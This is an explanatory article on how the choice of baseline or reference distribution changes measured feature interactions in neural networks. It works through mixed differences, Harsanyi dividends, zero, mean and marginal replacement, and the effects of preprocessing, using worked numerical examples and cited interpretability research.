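# How the choice of baseline and reference distribution changes measured feature interactions in neural networks

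## What a feature interaction is and why measuring one needs a reference

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more inputs on a model's output, beyond what each input does alone. The idea is older than machine learning. In the nineteenth century, John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran factorial experiments, which cover every combination of the treatments, at the Rothamsted agricultural station (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020, *How does this interaction affect me?*). If nitrogen and phosphate each add a little to a crop when used alone, but add far more together than those two amounts combined, the treatments interact.

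A trained neural network needs a value for every input, so researchers can't simply leave one out, as an agricultural experimenter can leave nitrogen off a plot. To see how the network behaves "without" an input, they replace its value with another, such as zero, an average, or a value from another example. The interaction they measure then depends on both the network and the replacement value.

### Additive functions and interactions

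A feature is one input to the network: a column of a table, a region of an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Write $f(x)$ for the output on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and take that output to be a single number, such as the score for one class in an image classifier. An additive function is a sum of functions of one feature each, plus a constant:

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d).$$

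Each $g_i$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear. For example, $x_1^2 + \sin x_2$ is nonlinear but still additive. Changing $x_1$ from one value to another shifts the output by the same amount for every value of $x_2$.

Features interact when a function is not additive across them. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu define this formally in the paper that introduced Archipelago, a method for finding and scoring interactions. A function $f$ contains a non-additive interaction among the features in a set $I$ if it cannot be written as a sum of $|I|$ functions that each ignore a different member of $I$. For example, features 1 and 2 interact if $f$ cannot be written as the sum of one function that ignores feature 1 and another that ignores feature 2. Equivalently, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say that two variables interact if the effect of changing one depends on the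 value of the other.

In $x_1x_2 + x_3$, features 1 and 2 interact, and feature 3 interacts with neither. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$, every pair of features interacts, but the three do not interact as a group, because each term leaves one feature out. Tsang and colleagues note that whenever three features do interact as a group, every pair of them interacts too.

Neural networks easily produce interactions. A common building block is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ is non-additive. When $x_2$ is very negative, small changes in $x_1$ have no effect, and when $x_2$ is large, they change the output by the same amount.

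### Masking and the value function

Masking an input means keeping the actual values of some features and replacing the rest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this step in 26 explanation methods. Most models need all their features to make a prediction, so each of these methods needs a rule for removing features.

Such a convention turns the network into a value function $v(S)$, the output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their actual values. If a single fixed vector $b$, the baseline, supplies the replacements, then

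$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of removed features. If the replacements come from a distribution, the reference distribution, then $v(S)$ is the average output over draws from it. A baseline is the special case of a reference distribution with one point.

Covert and colleagues impose two conditions on a proper removal. When every feature is present, $v$ must equal the network's output, and $v(S)$ must not depend on the original values of the features outside $S$. The second condition excludes some popular techniques, such as blurring part of an image. Large shapes such as mountains remain recognisable after blurring, so the output can still depend on what the blurred region originally showed.

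Neither condition determines which replacement to use. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. This is the researcher's interpretation, since the network receives an ordinary number either way. An input with $d$ features has $2^d$ feature subsets $S$. The value for the full set comes from the unaltered input, and all the other values depend on the reference.

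### The mixed difference

Start with two features and four evaluations: $v(\emptyset)$ with both removed, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ with one kept, and $v(\{1,2\})$ with both kept. Restoring feature 1 alone changes the output by $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and restoring feature 2 alone changes it by $v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)$. Restoring both changes it by $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$. Subtracting the two separate changes from the joint one leaves the mixed difference:

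$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

Tsang and colleagues interpret the mixed difference geometrically. With a fixed baseline, the four inputs are the corners of a rectangle, and the four outputs are heights above those corners. If one plane passes through all four heights, the mixed difference is zero. Otherwise, its size is the vertical distance between the fourth height and the plane through the other three.

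As an example, take $f(x_1,x_2) = 10 + 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, the input $(2,3)$ and the baseline $(0,0)$.

| Features kept | Input to the function | $v(S)$ | Part not due to smaller sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| {1} | (2, 0) | 18 | 8 |
| {2} | (0, 3) | 19 | 9 |
| {1, 2} | (2, 3) | 39 | 12 |

The mixed difference is $39 - 18 - 19 + 10 = 12$. The main effects, meaning the parts due to each feature alone, are 8 and 9.

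With more than two features, measuring the interaction between a pair also requires specifying which of the others are present. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the interaction of a pair in the presence of a stated set $T$ of other features. In the phrase "not very bad", for example, a sentiment classifier may combine "very" and "bad" differently when "not" is present than when a blank replaces it. The mixed differences in the two cases are both valid, but they measure the interaction in different contexts.

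### The dividend

The last column of the table holds the dividends. The dividend of a set is the part of $v(S)$ that smaller subsets of $S$ have not already accounted for. To compute it, start from the empty set, whose dividend is $v(\emptyset)$, and work upwards, each time subtracting the dividends of all smaller subsets. Writing out the subtractions gives a sum with alternating signs, the pattern that mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion:

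$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For three features, $m(S)$ is the value with all three present, minus the three values with only two present, plus the three values with only one present, minus the value with none. Game theorists call $m(S)$ the Harsanyi dividend, a term from work on how to divide a coalition's proceeds among its members. In combinatorics, it is the Möbius transform of $v$.

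A pair's dividend equals its mixed difference with every other feature removed. When other features are present, the two can differ. For example, take $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. The dividend of features 1 and 2 is 0. Their mixed difference is also 0 when feature 3 is removed, but it is 1 when feature 3 is present, because it then includes the triple's dividend of 1. In general, a pair's mixed difference in the context $T$ is the sum of the dividends of all sets formed by adding a subset of $T$, possibly empty, to the pair.

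Dividends always add up to the value function; in the table, $10 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 39$. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that the dividend is the only measure for which this holds for every subset. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) treats the dividend as the extra benefit that inputs produce together, beyond what they produce singly or in smaller groups. The sum is exact by arithmetic for any value function, even one built on an absurd baseline, so a perfect reconstruction of the output is not evidence that the reference was sensible.

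The practical difficulty is the number of dividends, which exceeds a million for just twenty features. Researchers still use dividends on large models, with some further selection. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses the Möbius transform to decompose a language model's prediction scores on masked inputs, and reports that a single input usually yields 50 to 150 interactions, many of them recognisable as phrases.

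### Whether features interact, and how strongly

The claim that features 1 and 2 interact somewhere on a network's domain needs no baseline. It is easy to confuse with the claim that they interact with strength 12 at the input $(2,3)$, which does need one.

Existence is a property of the function alone, because the definition of a non-additive interaction never mentions removal. A short argument shows how this fits with the mixed difference. Take a function of two features, fix any baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, and suppose that the mixed difference is zero at every input. Rearranging the four terms gives

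$$f(x_1,x_2) = f(x_1,b_2) + f(b_1,x_2) - f(b_1,b_2),$$

which is a function of $x_1$ plus a function of $x_2$ plus a constant, so $f$ is additive. Conversely, if $f$ is additive, the terms cancel for every input and every baseline. Anyone who could check all inputs would therefore reach the same verdict from any starting baseline. (With more features the check must also cover every setting of the others. "All inputs" includes combinations that never occur in the data, which matters once inputs are correlated.)

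No one can check every input of a large network, so in practice we rely on a handful of evaluations. With a fixed baseline, a single nonzero mixed difference proves that an interaction exists, but a single zero does little to show that none exists. For $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at the input $(2,3)$ with a baseline of zero, the mixed difference is $5 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 0$, although the function is non-additive. At the input $(2,-3)$ with the same baseline, it is $-2$. In the appendix that derives their test, Tsang and colleagues state that a zero mixed difference is equivalent to additivity on the small grid where each feature takes either its actual value or its baseline value. A zero does not constrain the function at any other point.

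The strength of an interaction, by contrast, depends on the baseline. If we keep the function in the table and the input $(2,3)$ but move the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the four values become 19, 25, 29 and 39. The mixed difference is now $39 - 25 - 29 + 19 = 4$, down from 12. The main effects change from 8 and 9 to 6 and 10, and the constant rises from 10 to 19. The total is still 39, but it is divided differently between the starting point, the features acting alone, and the features acting together.

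The mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$, refers to no baseline, and for this function it is 2 everywhere. Friedman and Popescu use it in their criterion for numeric variables, under which an interaction exists if the square of this derivative has a positive average. But the derivative gives the interaction per unit of change in each feature, so converting it into an amount of output requires a distance to move and therefore a starting point. It is also nearly useless for ReLU networks, whose functions consist of linear pieces joined at folds. The second derivative is zero on every piece, and all of the non-additivity comes from the folds.

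Averaging over many inputs does not remove the dependence either, because the average depends on how those inputs are distributed. Friedman and Popescu square the part of a pair's joint effect that the two separate effects don't capture, then average it over the data. Dividing the result by the variance of the pair's joint effect gives a way to test whether an interaction is present. Dividing by the variance of the model's whole output gives a measure closer to the interaction's importance. The two measures can differ sharply, and Friedman and Popescu warn that a highly significant interaction may have little influence on the predictions.

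*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2009) gives a general method for splitting any function of $d$ variables into $2^d$ terms, one for each subset of the variables. The terms depend on the choice of $d$ projections, each of which takes one variable out of the function. Fixing a variable at a baseline value is one such projection, and averaging over it is another.

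### Four kinds of replacement

Most work uses one of four conventions for replacing removed features. Zero replacement sets each removed feature to 0. Mean replacement sets each one to its average over the data. Marginal replacement draws the removed features from the data without regard to the values of the kept features, and averages the resulting outputs. Conditional replacement does the same, but draws from the distribution of the removed features given the values of the kept ones. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that score single features. For the large family of these methods based on game theory, they consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice. Interaction scores use the same value functions, but each score takes more masked evaluations to compute.

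### Why this matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain a network by explaining its parts. This works to the extent that the parts contribute separately. A part-by-part explanation leaves out effects that the parts produce only in combination, so anyone who gives one needs to know how much of the network's output comes from those effects.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures the problem for internal components. A crosscoder is an auxiliary model that describes a network's activations, across many layers at once, as combinations of a large set of learned features. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the researchers kept only the learned feature with the largest contribution to each neuron in one layer, for each token, and set the others to zero. With a standard crosscoder, this preserved about 10% of the performance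 that the full set of features recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 63%.

The jump is large, but the shortfall tends to overstate interaction, because setting the smaller features to zero discards everything they do at that neuron, including contributions that an additive function could have captured. The percentages also depend on the choice of zero, both as the replacement for each discarded feature and in the bottom of the performance scale, which is the model's loss with every feature in the layer set to zero. A different replacement could change the percentages.

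## Fixed baselines: zero, the mean and other single values

Using a fixed baseline to remove features takes the least computation, because each value $v(S)$ takes one run of the network, whereas averaging over a reference distribution takes one run per draw. It is also the easiest convention to analyse, because for simple functions every dividend has a short formula in terms of $b$.

### The usual choices

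When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the zero baseline is a black image. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn identify it as the first baseline proposed for image inputs.

The mean baseline is often not a possible input. If 40% of the people in a dataset own a home, the mean of the 0/1 home-ownership column is 0.4, a value that nobody has. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) makes this point about binary variables in general.

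Blurring replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Each image therefore has its own baseline, so interactions in two images are measured against different reference points. Blurring also leaves broad shapes in place, as the mountain example showed.

For text, a token can be replaced with the mask token, a vocabulary entry that some language models use in training to stand for a hidden word. Other options are to replace the token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents it inside the network, with zeros, or to substitute a neutral word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the meaning "beginner". If "new" replaced "green", the sentence would still suggest a beginner, and the measured interaction would probably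 be smaller than with a mask token.

### A product of two features

The simplest interacting function is $f = x_1x_2$. With a baseline $(b_1, b_2)$, its four values are $b_1b_2$ with both features removed, $x_1b_2$ and $b_1x_2$ with one kept, and $x_1x_2$ with both kept. Subtracting upwards gives the dividends:

$$m(\emptyset) = b_1b_2, \quad m(\{1\}) = (x_1-b_1)\,b_2, \quad m(\{2\}) = b_1(x_2-b_2), \quad m(\{1,2\}) = (x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2).$$

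At the input $(2,2)$, where the output is 4, four baselines give four different accounts:

| Baseline | Constant | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

Every row adds up to 4. With the baseline $(0,0)$ the whole output is interaction, and with $(2,0)$ none of it is.

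The third row has a zero because feature 1 already has its baseline value, so "removing" it changes nothing. For any function, a dividend is zero whenever a feature in its set has its baseline value. Statisticians call this way of splitting a function the anchored decomposition, which Mase and colleagues trace back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969. The function must have a value at every mixture of the input and the baseline, but the decomposition needs no assumption about how the features are distributed. One drawback for images is that, with a black baseline, a region that is already black, such as the pupil of an eye, takes part in no measured interaction, even if the network relies heavily on its being dark.

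The interaction in the last row is negative because the input is below the baseline in feature 1 and above it in feature 2, which makes the product of the two differences negative. This is common with a mean baseline, since many inputs are above average in one feature and below average in another. For this function, it never happens with a zero baseline and positive inputs. Changing the baseline can therefore reverse a claim that two features "reinforce" or "oppose" each other, even if the network stays the same.

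The ranking of inputs can also reverse. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the interaction is 4 at $(2,2)$ and 5 at $(5,1)$. With a baseline of $(1,1)$, it is 1 at $(2,2)$ and 0 at $(5,1)$. Someone searching a dataset for the examples with the strongest interaction would pick different ones depending on the baseline.

### A product of three features

With a third feature, a pair's interaction also depends on the baseline of a feature outside the pair. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, the dividend of features 1 and 2 is

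$$m(\{1,2\}) = (x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)\,b_3.$$

Removing feature 3 sets it to its baseline value, which still multiplies the other two features. The dividend for features 1 and 2 is therefore zero only when that value is zero or when feature 1 or 2 equals its own baseline. The table gives the dividends at $(2,2,2)$, where the output is 8.

| Baseline | Constant | Main effects (total) | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
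|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the baseline of feature 3 changes between the first two rows, and this moves half of the output from the triple to the pair $\{1,2\}$. In an image cut into a hundred regions, the dividend of any two regions likewise depends on the network's output when the other 98 are at their baseline values.

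The pair's dividend of 4 reflects a real interaction, because features 1 and 2 interact in $x_1x_2x_3$, as every pair inside an interacting triple does. The zero baseline assigns all of this interaction to the triple. The earlier rule for pairs also holds for dividends of larger sets, so a fixed baseline can miss an interaction but cannot create one.

### What survives a change of baseline

Fumagalli and colleagues work out the general case for two features with linear terms and a product, $f = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$. The main effect of feature 1 is

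$$(\beta_1 + \beta_{12}b_2)(x_1 - b_1),$$

and the interaction is $\beta_{12}(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$. These formulas account for the changes in the earlier worked example, where $\beta_{12} = 2$.

The coefficient $\beta_{12}$ is the same for every baseline, so dividing the interaction by $x_1-b_1$ and $x_2-b_2$ always recovers it. The slope of feature 1's main effect, $\beta_1 + \beta_{12}b_2$, changes with the baseline of the other feature. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_{12}$ are both positive, the slope is negative when $b_2$ is negative enough.

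A theorem by Fumagalli and colleagues explains the pattern. A smooth function that equals its Taylor series can be written as a sum of powers and products of the distances $x_i - b_i$. The dividend of a set $S$ is the sum of all the terms that involve exactly the features in $S$. Moving the baseline amounts to expanding the same function around a new centre. For $x_1x_2$ around $(1,1)$, the expansion is

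$$1 + (x_1-1) + (x_2-1) + (x_1-1)(x_2-1),$$

whose four terms are the four dividends in the second row of the first table.

Re-expanding a polynomial around a new baseline adds part of each product to the smaller products it contains, but never to larger ones. If no feature has a power above one, the coefficient of a product is the same for every baseline as long as no larger product in the polynomial contains it. For example, when $x_1x_2x_3$ is expanded around a baseline $b$, the coefficient of $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)(x_3-b_3)$ is always 1, while the coefficient of $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$ is the baseline value $b_3$.

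With higher powers, dividing by the distances no longer removes the baseline. The interaction in $x_1^2x_2$ is $(x_1^2-b_1^2)(x_2-b_2)$, and dividing it by the two distances leaves $x_1+b_1$, which still contains the baseline. The coefficient of the highest-degree term, $(x_1-b_1)^2(x_2-b_2)$, is still 1, but the interaction is the sum of that term and a lower-degree term, and a single measurement cannot separate them.

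The choice of baseline limits what the field's uniqueness theorems establish. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, once the baseline is fixed, a function splits into synergy functions in exactly one way. A synergy function of the set $S$ varies with every feature in $S$ and no others, and it is zero whenever any feature in $S$ takes its baseline value. The product $x_1x_2$ is a synergy function of its two features for the baseline $(0,0)$ but not for $(1,1)$, because it equals $x_2$ rather than zero when $x_1 = 1$. The theorem gives one decomposition per baseline but no way to choose between them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the user has already chosen a baseline that suits the model. They allow that some models may have no baseline that represents absence, and think baseline methods may be unsuitable for those models.

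### Preprocessing moves the baseline

Most networks do not receive their data in the original units. A common step is standardisation, which replaces each feature $x_i$ with

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. Setting $z_i$ to zero is the same as setting $x_i$ to its mean. Suppose that two teams each train a network that computes $x_1x_2$ perfectly, one on raw data and the other on standardised data, and that both features have a mean of 1. Both teams use a "zero baseline" at the input $(2,2)$. The first reports an interaction of 4 and the second an interaction of 1.

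Other scalings put zero elsewhere. Dividing a feature by its largest absolute value leaves zero where it was, and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 puts zero at the smallest observed value. Zero is a worse baseline for categorical features, because its meaning depends on the encoding. Label encoding numbers the categories, so zero means whichever category happened to get that number, if any did. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so a row of zeros means no category at all. Dummy encoding drops one of those columns, so a row of zeros means the category whose column was dropped.

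Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how much the baseline matters for methods that score single features. They trained networks on simulated data from additive functions of 12 features, repeated each setting 200 times, and measured how well the scores correlated with the true effects. On unscaled data, the correlation fell for methods with a zero baseline as the effects became less linear. For methods that let the user choose the baseline, switching to the mean largely restored it. On standardised data, most methods agreed with one another, except those that use plain gradients or weight positive and negative contributions unequally. Koenen and Wright conclude that differing baselines are the main cause of the disagreements other researchers had reported between such methods.

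That conclusion is less reassuring for interactions. In an additive function, moving the baseline shifts each feature's effect by a constant, which doesn't affect a correlation. In $x_1x_2$, moving $b_2$ changes the slope of feature 1's main effect, and moving either baseline value can reorder the interactions. Koenen and Wright used data without interactions and left interactions to future work.

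The same arithmetic applies to black and grey baselines for images. If a program subtracts the average colour before passing an image to the network, a zero baseline is close to grey. The black pupil, which could not interact with anything under a black baseline, can now have a large interaction because it is far from the baseline.

Similarly, in text models, a zero embedding and a mask token are different baselines, even though both hide a word. The mask token has its own learned embedding, which is generally not zero. Some models also add a position vector to each word's embedding. In those models, zeroing the embedding before the addition gives a different baseline from zeroing it afterwards. The term "zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous unless the preprocessing and the point in the network where the zeros go in are also specified.

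### How one interaction becomes many

The tables above treat all baselines alike. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, another version of the paper on masked states mentioned earlier, argue that some baselines are wrong, and they calculate what the error does. They consider a function that is a single product over a set $S$ of features,

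$$f = w\prod_{j \in S}(x_j - \delta_j),$$

and take $\delta_j$ as the correct baseline for feature $j$. Any feature at that value makes the whole product zero, much as a missing eye or beak might stop a network from recognising a bird's head. With every baseline value correct, the only nonzero dividend belongs to the full set, and it equals the output.

Now suppose that $m$ of the baseline values are wrong. Ren and colleagues prove that the product splits into at most $2^m$ pieces, which they call patterns. The dividend of a subset $S'$ has a simple form that shows why:

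$$m(S') = w\prod_{j \in S'}(x_j - b_j)\prod_{j \in S \setminus S'}(b_j - \delta_j).$$

The second product runs over the features left out of $S'$. If any of those features has a correct baseline, its factor is zero and so is the dividend. Every pattern with a nonzero dividend must therefore include all the features with correct baselines, while each of the $m$ others can be in or out. This gives at most $2^m$ such patterns, since a pattern's dividend is also zero if one of its features equals its baseline.

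A second theorem gives the number of patterns of each size. With two wrong baseline values, a product of five features splits into one pattern of three features, two of four, and one of five. If all five values are wrong, there are 32 patterns, including the constant. Ren and colleagues use $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5$ at the input where every feature is 1 as a test case, with 0.5 as one of the wrong baselines. When all five baselines are 0.5, the formula gives a value of 1/32 for each of the 32 dividends. The mean of a binary feature that is "on" half the time is also 0.5, so using the mean as the baseline for such features splits a pure five-way interaction into 32 patterns of equal strength, including ten pairs and ten triples.

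Their worked example has two features, $f = w(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$, at the input $(3,4)$. With the correct baseline $(2,3)$, the output $w$ is all interaction. With the baseline $(1,1)$, the calculation runs as follows:

| Features kept | Input | $v(S)$ | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | $w(-1)(-2) = 2w$ | $2w$ |
| {p} | (3, 1) | $w(1)(-2) = -2w$ | $-4w$ |
| {q} | (1, 4) | $w(-1)(1) = -w$ | $-3w$ |
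| {p, q} | (3, 4) | $w(1)(1) = w$ | $6w$ |

The dividends add up to $w$, as they must. The interaction has grown to six times the output, and large constants and main effects of both signs offset it, so a wrong baseline can inflate an interaction as well as dilute it. A wrong baseline also distorts scores for single features. The Shapley value, a standard single-feature score, divides each dividend equally among its features. Each feature gets $0.5w$ under the correct baseline, but under $(1,1)$ feature $p$ gets $-w$ and feature $q$ gets $0$.

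The correct baseline value can be nonzero. For features that are 0 or 1, the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$" equals $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$, and the product is 0 when either feature is 1. A baseline of $(1,1)$ decomposes the output at $(0,0)$ into a constant of 1 and a single interaction of $-1$, while a baseline of $(0,0)$ decomposes the output at $(1,1)$ into two main effects of 1 and an interaction of $-1$. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* handles such cases by splitting a language model's score into an "and" part and an "or" part, and it reserves the "or" part for words that can substitute for one another.

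### Functions without known zeros

These theorems apply when the function is a product and its zeros $\delta_j$ are known. The algebra is sound, but if either condition fails, the word "correct" loses its meaning in several ways.

A feature may appear in two products that become zero at different values of that feature. In $x_1x_2 + (x_1-1)x_3$, the correct baseline for feature 1 is 0 in the first product and 1 in the second. Either choice splits one of the two products, and no other value does better. Ren and colleagues encountered this problem when they assigned correct baselines to variables in a set of test functions from earlier work on interaction detection. They could do so for 61 of the 92 variables. The others included variables that interacted with nothing and variables with conflicting patterns, both of which they left out of the evaluation.

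Some products are never zero. For example, $e^{x_1+x_2}$ is the product of $e^{x_1}$ and $e^{x_2}$, and neither factor is ever zero, so every baseline leaves a constant and usually two main effects.

Even when zeros exist, their location may depend on how the function is written. Ren and colleagues give the example $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3(x_4-1)$, which expands to $3.2x_1x_2 + 1.5x_3x_4 - 1.5x_3$. The first form has two patterns and suggests a baseline of 1 for feature 4, while the second has three and suggests 0. They choose the first by Occam's razor because it has fewer patterns, and their method for learning a baseline from a trained network is based on the same preference. The preference is reasonable, but it comes from the analyst, since both expressions describe the same function.

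For a neural network the choice is harder still, because a ReLU is zero over a whole region. Take $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at the input $(2,3)$, where the output is 5:

| Baseline | Constant | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−5, −5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last row is the best by pattern count because it has only one pattern, and the output is then entirely interaction. Any baseline with $b_1 \le -3$ and $b_2 \le -2$ gives the same result, so the rule does not determine a unique baseline. Yet many people would find the first row a more natural description, since the function adds its inputs between $(0,0)$ and $(2,3)$.

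Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed a network, *HarsanyiNet*, for which the assumption holds. Each hidden unit depends on a specific set of features and outputs zero if any of them takes its baseline value. The network's output is a weighted sum of these units, so the dividend of a set is the weighted sum of the units that depend on exactly that set. The baseline is zero because the units use ReLUs. For images, Chen and colleagues first pass the pixels through an ordinary convolutional layer and a ReLU, then treat the results as the input features, with zero meaning absent. The network correctly classified 99.16% of the handwritten digits in MNIST and 89.34% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Its structure guarantees the zeros, but training an ordinary network does not impose that structure.

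### The mean baseline and the average output

The mean baseline generally does not average a feature out, though many people choose it believing that it does. A network's output on an average input can differ from the average of its outputs. For example, if a feature is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, its mean is 0 and $\text{ReLU}(0) = 0$, but the average of $\text{ReLU}(-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(1)$ is 0.5.

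Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the mean baseline gives the same dividends as averaging over the data if the function is linear, or if the features are independent and the function is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one. The product $x_1x_2$ has this second form, so the two methods agree on it when the features are independent. When the features are correlated, the average of $x_1x_2$ is $\mu_1\mu_2$ plus their covariance, and the mean baseline leaves out the covariance. A ReLU network generally has neither form, even when its inputs are independent.

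## Averaging over the data: marginal reference distributions

A marginal reference distribution replaces removed features with values from the data and averages the network's outputs, whereas the mean baseline averages the inputs. To remove a person's income, for example, one replaces it with the incomes of many other people in turn, keeps the person's other features fixed, and averages the predictions. This avoids picking a single baseline, but the measured interaction still depends on which people supply the replacements and how often each appears.

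### The marginal value function

The marginal value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw of the removed features. The draw ignores the kept values $x_S$, so a retired person and a student receive replacement incomes from the same pool. As Fumagalli and colleagues note, this is the quantity behind partial dependence plots, which statisticians use to show how a model's average output changes with one or two features. In practice, researchers estimate $v(S)$ from a sample of data rows, the background sample.

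### Whole rows, separate draws and uniform values

When two or more features are missing, their replacements can be drawn in more than one way. Taking them all from the same data row preserves the relationships among the removed features, while drawing each one separately from its own column breaks them. A third option is to draw every possible value with equal probability, regardless of the data. Covert and colleagues treat these as three distinct removal strategies.

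Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, compare them on a toy model that recommends hiring a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, and it splits into these dividends:

| Source of replacements | Constant | Male alone | Lifting alone | Interaction |
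|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rows | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Separate draws | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Uniform values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first two rows differ only in $v(\emptyset)$, the value with both features removed. A complete data point drawn at random is a man who lifts well 50% of the time, whereas drawing the two features separately produces one with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The interactions therefore differ by the same 0.05.

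Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula for a product $\beta_{12}x_1x_2$. When the two features are drawn separately, the interaction is $\beta_{12}(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the feature means. Drawing whole rows instead adds $\beta_{12}\sigma_{12}$, where $\sigma_{12}$ is the covariance of the two features. In this example, both terms happen to equal 0.05.

Both ways of drawing replacements from the data give "male" a much smaller main effect than "lifting", although the model treats the two features symmetrically. Nine in ten replacements are already male, so restoring the applicant's sex changes little. Drawing replacements uniformly removes this asymmetry, but Merrick and Taly warn that in realistic problems uniform sampling can draw so many irrelevant outliers that it hides how the model usually behaves.

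The names for these options are easy to confuse. Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal" for separate draws, while Fumagalli and colleagues use "joint marginal" for whole rows. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) follows Merrick and Taly's usage and reports that analysts rated the separate-draw version the clearest. That rating only concerns readability, and separate draws produce more impossible combinations of feature values than whole rows do.

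Shrinking the background sample can also change the reference distribution. SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values, can use a few cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, instead of data rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that this summary does not necessarily approximate the same quantity as a random sample of rows, because it defines a different value function. Extra computation will not remove the resulting difference. With only one cluster, centred on the average row, the summary is the mean baseline.

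### An average of single-baseline interactions

Each background row $r$ can serve as a fixed baseline, with its own value function $v_r$ and its own dividends $m_r(S)$. The marginal value function is the average of the $v_r$. A dividend only adds and subtracts values of $v$, with signs that do not depend on $r$, so the average passes through the sum:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\mathbb{E}_r[v_r(T)] = \mathbb{E}_r[m_r(S)].$$

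The dividend under a marginal reference distribution is therefore the average of the single-baseline dividends. Merrick and Taly use the same decomposition for Shapley values, as does *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026). The decomposition requires $r$ to come from the same distribution for every subset $T$, which rules out conditional replacement.

The four baselines used earlier for $x_1x_2$ at the input $(2,2)$ can serve as a dataset with rows $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(3,1)$. Their interactions were 4, 1, 0 and −1, so the marginal interaction is their average, 1. The constant also averages to 1, and the main effects of features 1 and 2 average to 0 and 2. Feature 1's main effect averages to 0 because its two nonzero values, 1 and −1, cancel.

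Interactions can cancel completely in the same way. If the features are independent and $x_1$ equals its mean, the interaction in $x_1x_2$ averages to zero for every value of $x_2$, even though individual rows may give large interactions of opposite signs.

*How do features act in an individual prediction* (Oh, 2026) deals with this by computing a mixed difference for every background row and reporting both the mean and the mean absolute value, which are 1 and 1.5 in the four-row example. Oh also warns against reading too much into the sign of the mean, since a product with a negative coefficient has a positive interaction whenever one feature is above its mean and the other is below. In Oh's model of medical insurance charges, the interaction component of smoking changes sign at a body-mass index of 30.

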